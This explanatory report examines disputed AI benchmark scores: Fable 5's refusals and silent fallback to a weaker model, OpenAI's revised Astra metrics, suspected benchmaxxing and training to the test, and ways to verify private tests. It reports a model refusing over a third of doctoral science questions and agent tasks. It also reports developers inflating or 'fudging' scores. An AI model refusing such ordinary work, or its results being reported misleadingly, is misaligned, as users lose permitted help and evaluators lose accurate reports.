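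The refusal is good evidence that ARC Prize will hold a major AI company to a rule, even when that means going without a score that many people want. It also shows that a company's terms of service can delay independent testing, even if that isn't their purpose.

ARC Prize eventually got scores for Fable 5, and its results page lists 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. If those scores come from semi-private items, either Anthropic granted an exemption or ARC Prize relaxed its rule, but the page doesn't give the terms. The page has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or September's Fable 5.1, but it has scores on all three benchmarks for Fable 5.2.

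The missing ARC-AGI-3 scores may be due to a lack of testing time rather than retention. In July, ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning setting because it had little time for testing.

Other evaluators had a different problem with Fable 5, which did not answer every prompt itself. Anthropic screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. In the API, which most evaluators used, Fable 5 refused flagged prompts unless the evaluator turned on the same fallback. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded a switch between models in a separate log but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the log to find out which model they had tested.

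Vals AI, a testing company, published scores calculated in two ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the set of doctoral-level science questions, and came second. When refusals were counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The gap implies that Fable 5 refused at least 37% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which has fewer questions on the restricted topics, counting refusals as failures lowered its score by only 0.22 points.

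On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the evaluators separated the tasks Fable 5 finished alone from those Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group, 17.6% for the second, and 22.0% overall. The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. With that share, the overall rate would be 21.0% if every task counted equally, so the published figures probably use different counts or weights.

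Evaluators can reasonably count the fallback answers or leave them out. Counting them shows what a customer gets from the product. Leaving them out gives a better idea of Fable 5's own ability, but only on topics that Anthropic lets it answer. Anthropic can also adjust the screening at any time, so even a careful result may soon be out of date.

### The revised scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch article for Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies saved by an internet archive and found changes to five metrics.

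| Metric | Model | First version | Revised version | By 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | under review |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | no further change reported |
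| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | no further change reported |
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | no further change reported |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users, and that most tests have noise of a few percentage points. It was considering restoring Sol's original ExploitBench score because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't use.

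The FrontierMath scores match whole numbers of correct answers on the 41 private problems in that tier. Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34, while Sol went from 34 to 33 and back to 34. OpenAI must therefore have changed which answers it counted, perhaps by switching to a different run or reasoning setting. Fable 5.1's initial fall of four problems is almost ten percentage points, more than the "few percentage points" in OpenAI's explanation, although results on such a small test can vary by that much.

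Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last days before a launch, while companies are still settling the model version, harness and marking.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the changes mostly ran in OpenAI's favor. That was truer of the first revision than of the later figures. By the next day, OpenAI had restored the hallucination rates, and the Anthropic models still had their higher HealthBench scores. The main remaining change in Astra's favor was Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which was still 4.8 points lower than in the first version. Sol's higher ExploitBench score makes Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

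The archived copies show what changed and roughly when, but not why. OpenAI first blamed the article's withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally on something it couldn't disclose but said was unrelated to the scores. The technical document released with Astra is little help in assessing the hallucination rate. Reuel and Hardy found that it doesn't even give the number of test items.

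A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published article gave 99.99%. These scores are close to ARC Prize's results at maximum and high reasoning effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the better run. OpenAI says in the article that it reports the highest score at any effort level. The difference between its 99.99% and the 99.95% listed by ARC Prize is still unexplained.

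Independent tests support part of OpenAI's account. TNW reports that on a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, so the two tests evidently measure different things, but both show a large improvement. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the same score for both models on its general index, 61, which is five points behind Fable 5.1. Readers of OpenAI's article alone would probably have expected a bigger advance.

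Chen suggested that companies explain what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. A dated note with the old number, the new number and the reason would have resolved most of the questions about Astra's figures.

### Methods for settling a dispute

Each method below can answer some questions about a disputed score but not others.

| Method | What it can settle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
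| Rerunning on fresh items | Whether the score depended on the original items | The new items are harder or of a different kind |
| Removing components | Which part of a system the score depends on | Another part makes up for the missing one |
| Publishing transcripts | What the model did, and which model did it | The reasoning is hidden, or the items must stay secret |
| Rescoring saved answers | How much a faulty key or marking rule mattered | Nobody kept the answers to each item |
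| Withdrawing a result | Whether the publisher still stands by it | People keep repeating the old number |

Fresh test items helped in a dispute over Claude Opus 5, which scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

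In the record of play for a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It couldn't have learned them from that game, so it must have guessed them from similar ones. Ning thought the overall pattern was consistent with training on games of this type, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all.

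Transcripts can also support a high score. ARC Prize published examples of the notes Astra wrote while it played, including "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two mechanisms. Readers can compare the notes with the replay to check whether Astra understood what was happening in the game. Accurate notes are better evidence of Astra working out the rules than the final score is, but they don't prove that it had never practised on similar games.

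Rescoring saved answers is usually the cheapest method, and it works for disputes over refusals or wrong answer keys. Disputes over memory or instructions require a new run, which can be too expensive, as it was when ARC Prize changed its ARC-AGI-3 instructions.

An independent test can show that a public model scores lower than its developer reported, as happened with o3, but it can't show whether the developer meant to mislead anyone. Sometimes that comes out only when an insider reveals it. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

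### Secret tests and public tests

Outsiders can't check a private test's questions, answer key or difficulty, so they have to trust the test-maker. Independent verification was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The argument for private tests is that public ones leak into training data, which makes high scores hard to interpret even though anyone can check the questions.

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, and within months an outside group, FutureHouse, had reported many wrong answers in chemistry and biology. Nearly all of FrontierMath is private, and its 42% error rate became known only when Epoch AI, which made the test, audited it about a year and a half after the launch. But publishing FrontierMath's problems and solutions would have let every developer train on them.

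The worst arrangement is for only one competitor to see the test. The public can't check it for errors, and the competitor can still practise on it. FrontierMath was close to this in 2024, before Epoch AI created a holdout set.

Test-makers can make parts of a private test public without publishing the items. To verify an outside team's system, ARC Prize checks the team's code, replaces the public puzzles with semi-private ones and runs the program. The code has to be public, so other people can repeat every step except the run on the semi-private puzzles.

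A test-maker could also publish a digital fingerprint of its items and answer key before testing begins. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and changing even one character produces a different code. When the items become public, anyone can use it to confirm that they are the ones used in testing, though it wouldn't show that the answer key was correct.

Releasing a random sample of a test's items would help outsiders check the quality of the rest. If 15% of the items in a 120-item test were faulty, the chance that 20 randomly chosen items would all be sound would be less than 4%. The test-maker could no longer use the 20 released items in future tests.

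The case for keeping a test's puzzles secret weakens once the test is too easy to separate the best models. ARC Prize's results page has ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none above that. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles out of 100. Those puzzles could be unusually hard, or have a wrong answer key or more than one reasonable solution. ARC Prize can check the answers to find out, but outsiders can't until it publishes the puzzles.
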